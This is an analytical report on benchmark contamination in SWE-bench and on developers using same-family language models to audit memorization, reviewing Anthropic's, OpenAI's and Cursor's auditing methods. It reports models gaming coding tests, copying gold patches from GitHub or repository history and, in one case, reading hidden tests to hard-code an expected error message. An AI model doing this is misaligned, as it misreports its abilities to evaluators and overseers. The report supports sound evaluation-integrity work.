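# Using a Model to Audit Benchmark Memorization in Its Own Family

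## Benchmark contamination and why labs ask models to find it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Developers of large language models use benchmarks to compare a new model with older ones and with competitors' models. Most well-known benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the public web, so the training data may include a benchmark's problems and sometimes their solutions. A high score can then reflect either ability or recall, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

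Some developers now use their own models to check whether memorization explains a benchmark score. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, up from 80.8% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic checked the solutions with a program built on a Claude model and concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement. But Anthropic made both the checker and the model being checked, very likely trained them on much of the same text, and stood to gain from that conclusion. This report examines how far such a conclusion can be trusted.

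### How a SWE-bench task works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Programmers propose code changes, called pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

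For each task, the model receives the issue text and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The model sees neither the tests nor the gold patch, which is the human programmer's fix and serves as the reference solution. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and should still pass afterward. The model gets credit only if its patch passes all the tests.

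The tests check what the code does, so a patch can pass without resembling the gold patch. When a dozen different fixes would work, a word-for-word match needs an explanation, especially if the match is long. The gold patches in the original set average 32.8 changed lines, but many are far shorter.

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because some of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or had unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A model trained on public code has therefore had many chances to see these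 issues.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt at a harder benchmark with less contamination. It points out that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. A match with the gold patch on such a short change is very weak evidence of memorization, because any competent programmer might write the same line. Pro's reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from private code that the team bought from startups, and 858 are held out and unpublished. For the public and held-out sets, the team chose projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a derived work to license it on the same terms. They expected this to deter commercial developers from training on the code, though the licences create no technical barrier to doing so. Anthropic reported some signs of memorization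 on Pro, as it did on Verified.

The third variant, SWE-bench Multilingual, first appeared in *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper about producing training tasks for coding agents. Multilingual extends the format beyond Python, partly because agent builders had tuned their tools to Python and so to the original benchmark. In the results SWE-bench published with the new set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of Multilingual and 63% of Verified. The gap could come from harder languages or less familiar projects, and the two scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

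| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Languages | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 12 | Python | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Pro (public set) | 731 | 11 | Python, Go, JavaScript/TypeScript | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| Multilingual | 300 | 42 | Nine, without Python | 77.8% | 87.3% |

OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting Verified scores, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro tasks are broken. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released a repaired public set of 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them.

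### Contamination, memorization and runtime retrieval

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Memorization occurs when the model reproduces a solution from that data instead of working it out. In runtime retrieval, a model finds the published answer during the test, on the web or in files left in the test environment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a clear example of apparent memorization. A question from the AIME, a mathematics competition, asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability. The model calculated the probability as 27903/32768, which would make the sum 60,671. It then gave the correct answer, 237, although nothing in its working supported it.

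A model can also solve a contaminated item without relying on a memorized answer. CharXiv Reasoning is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found that most of its question-and-answer pairs were in Mythos Preview's training data. The company then wrote new versions of 100 items, with different answers and about the same difficulty. For instance, a new version might ask about the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. A model that relied heavily on memorized answers should have scored lower.

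Many cases lie between these two. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the exam in advance. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Its example is a Django task whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had information about a later version of the project but still had to write the code. Anthropic describes a case that is even harder to classify, in which Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, then at the very end produced a patch with the exact helper functions of the gold patch. Two careful readers could disagree about whether to label answers like these memorized or independent.

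Runtime retrieval is easier to detect and can be very common. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying reference solutions verbatim from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, the model failed 114 of those tasks. It still solved the other two thirds, so a copied answer does not show that the model lacked the ability to solve the task. Files inside the test environment can also leak answers, because a repository normally includes its change history, which may contain the later fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from that history. The research group Epoch AI blocks both routes. In the set-up documented in its *SWE-bench Verified*, the model has no network access and the history stops at the date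 of the issue.

Such measures do not address memorization. Dan and colleagues say this is true of their own locked-down protocol, because the public fixes are older than the models they tested.

### Why filtering the training data leaks

The obvious remedy is to remove benchmark material before training starts. Developers call this corpus-level decontamination, the corpus being the whole body of training text. Anthropic used three filters for Opus 4.5:

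- The substring filter deleted any document that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, which works well for multiple-choice tests.
- For longer material, Anthropic cut documents and benchmarks into overlapping runs of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap.
- The last filter searched for canary strings. A canary string is a unique random string that the makers of a benchmark place in its files, so that developers can filter those files out and can later test whether a model has seen them.

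All of these methods depend on the exact wording and formatting of the text, and Anthropic found that formatting changes alone could get documents past them. When it investigated the AIME questions, it found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the corpus. Somebody who discusses a competition problem on a forum has no reason to keep the original wording, let alone copy a canary string.

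Code is probably even harder to clean. Once maintainers merge a gold patch into a project such as Django, every later version contains it as a few ordinary lines in a long source file, and that file overlaps little with the text of the benchmark. To remove the fix from the training data, a developer would have to find it in every copy or leave out recent versions of popular projects, which are valuable for training coding models. Brand and Denain note that GitHub issues and pull requests also circulate in open datasets, where the problem and its solution appear together.

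After training, a developer has fewer options for dealing with a contaminated benchmark. It can leave out the score. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview on MMMU-Pro, a test built from exam and textbook material, after it found a large fraction of the images in the model's training data and saw no fair way to write new variants. Otherwise, the developer has to examine the model's answers.

### Why a model does the reading, and why it is often a sibling

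Anthropic screened five attempts at each of 1,528 problems from the three SWE-bench variants, which makes 7,640 patches for one model, and it screened the older models' attempts as well. At ten minutes a patch, a human reader would need more than 1,200 hours for Mythos Preview alone, and would have to be able to judge whether a given piece of code was the natural thing to write. For comparison, Dan and colleagues paid 23 engineers for 404 hours to settle the doubts about 200 flagged tasks.

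LLM judges, which are language models that score or label another model's output, are therefore appealing. OpenAI argues that models can now inspect patches and logs at a depth that was until recently "costly or impractical" at scale. Below, an auditor is an LLM judge asked to decide whether an answer was memorized or retrieved, and the subject model is the model whose answers the auditor examines.

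Related work suggests that such judges are useful but fallible. When OpenAI searched Pro for broken tasks, its agent-based pipeline found 200 and its human reviewers found 249. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check the flags from their largely automated audits, the engineers found that the flags on 45 tasks were wrong, mostly ones for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. Both projects looked for faulty tasks, so their figures do not carry over to memorization audits. The important measures for those audits are the auditor's miss rate (the share of memorized answers it fails to flag) and its false-alarm rate (the share of independently derived answers it flags).

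Developers probably use judges from their own company mainly because they are readily available. A developer can run its own model at any volume without a rival's usage limits or prices. Confidentiality is a weaker reason. Using an outside judge would mean giving an unreleased model's output to a competitor, but according to the same system card, Anthropic had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite and grade Mythos Preview's proofs from a mathematics olympiad. Anthropic also used two Claude judges, and acknowledged that they might be biased in the model's favor.

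A family here means one developer's line of models, and siblings are models in the same family. Siblings usually share training data and methods. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on web text, licensed and user data, and data it generated internally, and part of the later training used feedback from an AI system instead of human ratings. A developer that reuses these sources and methods for its next model passes on much of what the previous one learned, including any benchmark answers that the filters missed. Some siblings are even more closely related, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents as two configurations of a single model with different safeguards.

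Models can also learn from the output of other companies' models. *SWE-smith* trained an open Qwen model on 5,000 records of successful problem-solving, most of them produced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So even when a judge and the model it judges come from different developers, one may have been trained on the other's output.

Using a model to audit another model in its family creates two problems. The first is bias, which can take the form of self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants, or family preference, the same tendency toward a sibling model's output. The second can affect even an impartial judge: if it has memorized the same gold patches as the model it is auditing, it may mistake a recalled solution for the obvious one.

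### Three ways to audit

The most direct method is to compare the finished answer with the reference. Anthropic's auditor did this for the SWE-bench results and output a probability of memorization. The comparison needs only the two patches, so it works on any number of answers. It is weakest on short fixes, where solutions written without memorization look the same as the reference, and on memorized solutions that the subject model has reworded.

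An auditor can instead question the subject model. OpenAI used GPT-5 to get three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recite details of Verified tasks, and it abandoned the benchmark partly because of the results. An exact recitation of a gold patch is strong evidence that the patch was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the model used that memory during the test. A model that fails to recite the patch may also still recall the fix when it sees the code.

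The remaining method is to read the work log, which records the subject model's reasoning, its commands and their results. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 read every log from the runs with web access and flag answers that seemed to come from pages about the exam. Anthropic then marked the confirmed cases as wrong. This method works well for web access because the log records each download. It is less reliable for memorized answers, which a model may recall without leaving a trace in the log. The AIME answer stood out only because the working beside it led to a different number.

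## How Anthropic's Claude-based auditor screens coding solutions

Anthropic screened Claude Mythos Preview's SWE-bench results with the Claude-based auditor and a simple rule that looks for copied comments. The description fills about two pages of a 245-page system card. It explains fairly well how a score for one patch leads to the removal of a problem, but gives little detail about the auditor.

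### What the auditor reads and what it returns

The auditor compares a model's patch with the gold patch for the same problem and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model memorized the solution. Anthropic doesn't mention any other input, such as the issue text or the work log. The auditor presumably needs the issue text, though, because an odd name or phrase in a patch may come straight from the issue.

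Anthropic names two signals that the auditor weighs, and implies that there are others. One is code that matches the gold patch word for word even though other approaches would have worked. The other is a comment whose distinctive wording also appears in the gold patch. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect how a program runs, so the need to pass tests can't explain a match.

Another instruction requires the auditor to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce given the problem's constraints. For example, if an issue requires a parameter with a certain name, every correct patch will contain that name. Without this instruction, the screen would be useless on the short fixes that are common in SWE-bench Verified.

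To follow these instructions, the auditor must come up with other possible fixes and estimate how likely a programmer would be to choose each one. A text-matching program can't do this, which is the main argument for using a model. However, the auditor's own memorization of a gold patch could mislead it at this step.

### The rule for copied comments

The rule-based check flags a patch when its comments share substantial verbatim text with those in the reference solution. It gives the same result every time, and it is the only part of the screen that does not depend on a Claude model or what that model remembers.

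The rule has limited coverage, though, because many gold patches have no comments, and a model can recall the code but write its own comments. Programmers often copy a comment from a neighboring function when they add a similar case, so the rule may also wrongly flag a patch if the same copied comment appears in the gold patch. Anthropic does not say how much overlap counts as substantial, or how many patches the rule flagged.

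### An invented example

Suppose a website library has a function that turns page titles into web addresses. It keeps letters and digits and replaces everything else with hyphens. A user reports that a title such as "???" produces an empty address, and asks for an address that is never empty and that differs between such titles. The gold patch adds three lines, marked here with plus signs:

```
 def slugify(title):
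     slug = re.sub(r"[^a-z0-9]+", "-", title.lower()).strip("-")
+    if not slug:
+        # Old feed readers reject bare ids, so keep the prefix.
+        slug = "n-" + hashlib.sha1(title.encode()).hexdigest()[:7]
     return slug
```

If nothing is left of the title, the new code computes a checksum, which is a short code derived from the title, and puts `n-` in front of its first seven characters. The first candidate patch adds this instead:

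```
+    if not slug:
+        slug = "untitled-" + str(zlib.crc32(title.encode()))
```

The candidate's first line, `if not slug:`, also appears in the gold patch, and both patches contain `title.encode()`. Neither match is much evidence of memorization. The variable was already named `slug`, and `if not slug:` is the usual way to test for an empty string in Python. Checksum functions work on bytes, so any patch that uses one has to encode the title first. The two patches differ in the type of checksum and the prefix, where the programmer had a real choice. A good auditor should give this candidate a score near 0.

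The second candidate adds four lines:

```
+    if not slug:
+        # Old feed readers reject bare ids, so keep the prefix.
+        digest = hashlib.sha1(title.encode()).hexdigest()
+        slug = "n-" + digest[:7]
```

This version splits the long line in two, so a line-by-line comparison would match only `if not slug:`. But the comment gives a reason that does not appear in the issue. Unless some other file in the repository mentions feed readers, the model could hardly have worked out that reason. The comment rule would flag this patch, and the auditor should score it near 1.

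The case is harder if the second candidate leaves out the comment, because the rule then doesn't apply and the auditor has only the prefix and the seven-character length as evidence. The length is weak evidence because the version-control program Git usually shortens its own codes to seven characters, and many programmers do the same. The prefix is better evidence, although someone else could have thought of it. One careful auditor might assign 0.5 and another 0.8. If the model also changes `n-` to `page-`, the auditor has almost no evidence left to find by comparison, even if the model recalled the whole solution.

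The one real case that Anthropic describes is also mixed. Mythos Preview tested its own solution, then submitted the gold patch's exact helper functions, which are small functions that support the main change. Programmers can usually name helper functions and divide the work between them in many ways, so an exact match suggests recall. An auditor that sees only the two patches would probably give this one a high memorization score. But the work log shows that the model already had a tested solution, so it might have passed without the recall. A person or a model must have read the log to notice this, but Anthropic does not say who did, or how many other logs they read.

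### From scored patches to removed problems

Anthropic ran both detectors on every attempt by three models: Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to a cheaper line of Claude models. (One sentence names Sonnet 4.5 instead, apparently by mistake.) A single flagged attempt by any of the three removes the problem for all of them. In effect, a problem takes the highest score that any attempt at it received, and stays in only if that score is no higher than the threshold. These invented scores show how the rule works at a threshold of 0.7:

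| Invented problem | Highest score, Mythos Preview | Highest score, Opus 4.6 | Highest score, Sonnet 4.6 | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Removed |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Removed |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Kept |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Kept |

A single patch by Opus 4.6 excludes Problem B, even though nothing Mythos Preview wrote looked suspicious. Problem C stays in, although the auditor rated each of the three models as more likely than not to have memorized a solution.

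Removing the same problems for all three models makes the comparison fair in one respect, since they are all scored on an identical set. The effect on Mythos Preview's lead depends on which models solved the removed problems. If Opus 4.6 solved a problem from memory and Mythos Preview failed it, removing that problem widens the lead. Anthropic calls the rule conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes problems that only an older model may have memorized, but this does not show that the rule reduces the lead.

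The rule makes up for some of the auditor's misses. If a model reproduces a memorized patch in all five attempts, and the auditor misses half of such patches, the chance of missing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, assuming the misses are independent. They may not be, because an auditor that mistakes a memorized fix for an obvious one will probably do so on every attempt.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the three models makes five attempts, the auditor scores 15 patches per problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per patch and independent errors, it would remove 1 − 0.99¹⁵ of the problems, or about 14%, even if no model had memorized anything. In practice, false alarms would tend to recur on the same short fixes, which would lower the figure. Still, the share of problems removed is a poor measure of how much memorization there was.

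### The threshold and the reported results

Anthropic considers any after-the-fact identification of memorization approximate, so it recalculated each model's pass rate at thresholds across the full range from 0 to 1 rather than choosing one. At 1.0, all problems remain and the pass rates equal the headline scores. Lowering the threshold removes problems with weaker evidence of memorization.

It is unclear how the charts account for the comment rule. According to the text, a flag from either detector marks a problem as potentially memorized. But the charts include every problem at a threshold of 1.0, which would be impossible if the rule had removed any outright. Either the charts use only the auditor's scores, or Anthropic converted the rule's flags into scores by a method it does not describe.

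Anthropic singles out a threshold of 0.7, which removes between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. At that threshold, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last two columns of the table below are derived from these figures because Anthropic did not publish separate numbers for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Problems screened | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Problems removed at 0.7 | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
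|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 40 to 75 | 9.6 |
| Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | about 24 to 45 | 6.0 |
| Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | about 58 to 110 | 20.9 |

The same 3.5 points would be over a third of the lead on Multilingual but about a seventh on Pro. The card describes Multilingual as having 300 problems, but the screen includes only 297, and the card does not explain the missing three.

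Anthropic describes 0.7 as a deliberately "high-recall" setting, meaning one that catches a large share of memorized answers. The label is a little surprising because, if the scores were accurate probabilities, a cutoff of 0.7 would let through many patches that were probably memorized, as with problem C above. The setting might still have high recall because one suspicious patch out of 15 is enough to remove a problem, but this is a guess, since Anthropic published no measurement of recall.

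Mythos Preview stays well ahead of both older models at every threshold on all three benchmarks. The results become erratic at the strictest thresholds, where fewer than about 30 problems remain, and Anthropic attributes this to the small samples. With 30 problems, each one accounts for 3.3 points of the score.

The charts also show that as the filter relaxes and flagged problems return, the pass rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fall, while that of Mythos Preview stays roughly level. The flagged problems are therefore harder than average for the older models but not for the new one. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems.

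Anthropic writes early in the section that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and at the end that memorization "does not explain" it. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the filter can remove part of the lead and any memorized solutions the auditor missed would remain at every threshold. Anthropic also cites similar gains on internal benchmarks that were in no training corpus. These gains would be strong support, since the model could not have memorized the answers, but the section gives no figures for them.

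The screen did not cover SWE-bench Multimodal, a fourth variant that adds screenshots and design mockups to the issues. Anthropic ran this test on a public set of problems, and Mythos Preview scored 59.0% while Opus 4.6 scored 27.1%. That gain of almost 32 points is larger than on any of the three screened benchmarks. Anthropic's general statement about "SWE-bench improvements" is therefore broader than the screening.

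### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic describes the auditor as "Claude-based" but does not name the model. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both plausible candidates, since Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to review work logs from Humanity's Last Exam and Mythos Preview as one of the judges for the mathematics olympiad proofs in the same card. Either model would have judged its own patches, and Opus 4.6 would also have judged those of its successor.

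The choice of judge can make a large difference in other kinds of grading. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic cites a finding that changing the judge on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of the systems. When Anthropic tested models on scientific figures, its previous grader, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes lowered scores by failing to produce properly formatted grades, especially after long work logs.

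The auditor's prompt is also missing. The appendices cover safety and bias results, interviews with the model about its welfare, the websites Anthropic blocked during Humanity's Last Exam, and changes to the Multimodal test program, but not the memorization screen. Anthropic has published such a prompt before, in the appendix to its Opus 4.5 card, for grading a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp-Plus. The wording of these prompts can affect results. When Anthropic used its own prompt to regrade existing answers by OpenAI's GPT-5, the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. The SWE-bench auditor's results depend heavily on how its prompt defines "distinctive" and "any competent solver", and outsiders cannot repeat the audit without the prompt. Later cards, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, only refer readers back to the same section.

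The most serious omission is the auditor's error rates. Anthropic admits that its detectors are imperfect, but it reports neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate and does not mention having programmers check a sample of the verdicts. For the chart questions in CharXiv, it could compare scores on original and rewritten items without judging whether any answer was memorized, but the SWE-bench result depends on such judgments. Without error rates, a reader cannot tell whether the problems removed at 0.7 include most of the memorized ones or only those with the most obvious copying.

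## Audits that question a model or read its work log

An auditor that sees only the finished patch has to guess how the model arrived at it. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, looked for more direct evidence. OpenAI had one model question others about benchmark tasks to find out what they remembered. Cursor had a model read work logs to find out what another model had looked up.

### OpenAI's probe

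OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In February 2026 it published the results of a broader search, in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each Verified task. OpenAI left out reasoning models, presumably because a model that thinks at length could work out a fix and appear to remember it. The company acknowledged that the three models probably differ in ability.

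GPT-5 received the task's ID, the issue text, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of the subject model. It could change the instructions, the question and the prefill, a few opening words that the subject model must continue as if it had written them. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its next attempt.

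Because GPT-5 knew the answer, its questions could reveal it. A second judge checked each strong case for such leaks, and staff reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published. Those examples, one for each developer, are not equally convincing.

The Gemini example is the clearest. GPT-5 asked Gemini 3 Flash for the issue text and the patch, giving only the task's ID, which hints at neither. Gemini 3 Flash described the issue, which concerns line breaks at the end of usernames, and recited the whole fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two text patterns. It also gave the correct line numbers.

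The question to GPT-5.2 included part of the issue's title, about avoiding a database query when `username` is `None`. The model answered with the condition `if username is None or password is None`, which OpenAI describes as the exact gold patch. The condition matches, but the gold patch places it after two lines that look for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 placed it before them, where it could block valid logins. The title had also supplied half of the condition, so the answer could be partial recall or a good guess.

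When GPT-5 asked about a gold patch to the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function the patch had changed and quoted a two-line comment and four lines of code word for word. The patch deletes those lines, so the model could have learned them from an older copy of the file without ever seeing the patch. GPT-5's question had also mentioned that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. The example is good evidence that Opus 4.5 had memorized part of Astropy's source code, but much weaker evidence that it had memorized the solution.

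OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It published no rates, so readers cannot tell how many tasks each model gave strong responses on. It also did not name the judges or report their error rates. When it ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, it found cases that were "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model recited a complete gold patch, but it again gave no figures.

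The missing rates matter because GPT-5 was questioning a sibling alongside two competitors' models. A prober may be better at finding wording that draws out memorized content from its own family, which would make the sibling look more contaminated. A judge that favors its own family would make the sibling look less contaminated. Counts for each model alone would not be enough to identify these biases, but a second run with a Claude or Gemini model asking the questions would help.

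The method has an advantage over comparing patches because a reader can check a recitation against the gold patch without trusting any judge, as the examples above show. When a model recites nothing, though, the reader can't tell whether it has no memory of the patch or GPT-5 asked the wrong questions.

### Passing a broken test

The 31 nearly impossible tasks point to another kind of evidence, which is a model's use of details missing from the task description. OpenAI took 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that uses it has either guessed it or seen the fix.

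OpenAI's later audit of Pro looked for the same kinds of flaws. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then examined each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did, and the largest difference was in tasks whose tests check too little of the requested feature. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the audit does not measure how many broken tasks the filter missed.

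By then, the best score on Pro was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed enough broken tasks to make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Others require details that the issue leaves out, which a model might supply by luck, from memory or by downloading the fix. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown.

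Dan and colleagues have some evidence in the other direction. Before they repaired the instructions of 27 Pro tasks, every combination of model and software they tried had failed on 18 of them. The fixes for these tasks were public, and a model that recalled one would have known the detail missing from the instructions. This suggests that the models did not remember those fixes, or at least did not use them. It is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark, because the team found some of these tasks by looking at failed runs.

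### Cursor's log auditor

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditor that Cursor built to find runtime retrieval. The auditor read 731 logs of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. For each run, it received the problem statement and the full log, but not whether the run had passed, and decided whether the model had retrieved the known answer. Withholding the result was sensible, since an auditor might otherwise look harder for cheating in successful runs.

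According to the auditor, the model retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's change history. One model obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

A log can also show what prompted a search. In a SWE-bench Multilingual task about the command-line program jq, the model tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the test environment. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The model inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution instead of writing one, which the final patch would not have shown.

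Jain then replaced the repository's history with a single starting point, blocked network access except to approved sites that distribute software packages, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

That drop is much smaller than it would have been if the model had needed every fix it looked up. A score of 87.1% means about 637 solved tasks, and the model looked up the fix in 63% of those, or about 400. Losing all of them would have cut its score to about 32%. It actually lost about 103 tasks, so in roughly three out of four cases where it looked up the fix, it could apparently pass the tests without doing so. The estimate is rough because it compares two sets of runs, and some tasks change from pass to fail by chance. Dan and colleagues similarly found that about two thirds of copied solutions held up with GitHub blocked.

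The auditor's verdict therefore describes what the model did and is only weak evidence of what it could have done. Opus 4.8's ability lies between its score with every retrieved fix counted as a failure, which is far too low, and its score with every one counted as a success.

Blocking the network does not rule out memorization, so Opus 4.8 may have relied on memory for some of the roughly 534 tasks (73.0%) it still solved. The restrictions also cut off ordinary documentation, which a programmer would be free to consult, so part of the drop may be unrelated to copied fixes.

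The rerun confirms that retrieval raised the score, but not that the auditor's 63% is accurate. Jain does not name the model used as the auditor or report that people checked its verdicts. The results were at least unflattering to Cursor, whose own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on Pro, more than any other model in the study.

### Why estimates of retrieval differ

Other researchers have measured the same leak by removing the later change history and rerunning the models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) did this for Pro, with five runs per task, in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) covers Multilingual, where the test environments for languages other than Python still contained the fixes. Agents could find them by searching the history for pull request numbers given in the task descriptions.

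| Study | Model | Benchmark | What the study blocked | Open score | Restricted score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Opus 4.8 (max) | Pro | History and web | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Jain | Composer 2.5 | Pro | History and web | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Jain | Opus 4.6 | Pro | History and web | Not given | Not given | Under 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Pro | History | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
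| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Pro | History | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pro | History | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |
| Jain | Opus 4.7 (max) | Multilingual | History and web | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Opus 4.7 | Multilingual | History | Not given | Not given | 8.0 |

The results for Opus 4.6 on Pro conflict. Jain blocked the web as well as the history and found almost no effect, while Gupta and colleagues found a drop of nearly 7 points. VentureBeat reports that an audit by Datacurve, which makes a rival coding benchmark, labeled more than 12% of the Opus 4.6 runs it reviewed as cheating, because the model had read the fix in the history. That figure counts runs in which the model read the answer, so it could be well above the drop in score without the two conflicting.

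Different prompts may explain much of the conflict. Gupta and colleagues prompted Claude models to use their tools heavily, for example to "make 50+ tool calls", and a model that explores more is more likely to come across the history. Jain also saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told models to keep working without stopping. In a direct test, Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3-Coder Next, an open model, to inspect the history. It scored 64.51%, compared with 57.75% under the normal prompt and 43.39% with the later history removed.

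A retrieval rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up and may not hold for a different model or set-up. Jain concludes that newer models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. But when Dan and colleagues removed the fixes from the change history and ran the newer Claude Opus 5 with an open network, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site.

Gupta and colleagues also counted retrievals without a judge, by searching the logs of successful runs for a command that displays the exact change containing the gold patch. GPT-5.4 ran such a command on 5.33% of tasks, more than the 3.32 points it lost when the history was removed, so it evidently could have solved some of those tasks without seeing the patch. Opus 4.6 ran one on 4.67% of tasks, less than the 6.87 points it lost. The search misses cases where a model found the fix another way, such as by reading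 a later release, and the team treats its counts as minimums.

These leaks also affect how to interpret Anthropic's screening of Mythos Preview. The studies contradict Anthropic's description of Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage". Anthropic's account of the SWE-bench runs does not mention removing the history, blocking the web or systematically reviewing logs. Its patch comparison would probably flag a fix copied word for word from the history, but would mislabel it as memorized. The comparison would probably miss a retrieved fix that the model had reworded, whereas a log reviewer could look for the download.

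### Reviewing web research

A benchmark that tests web research cannot be run with the web blocked. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 review Mythos Preview's logs. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without them. For the earlier Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the logs, and staff read every log it flagged. In both cases, the reviewer and the model under review belonged to the same family.

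People who check only the flagged logs can correct false alarms but not misses. Anthropic later improved its detection pipeline, found three cases it had missed in Opus 4.6's exam results, and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. It then found three more on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found nine missed cases and lowered the BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

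These are small corrections, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. Readers can't calculate the first pipeline's miss rate from them, though, because they don't include the number of cases it caught. Missing three cases would be excellent if it had caught 300, but poor if it had caught only three. The improved pipeline may also have missed some cases.

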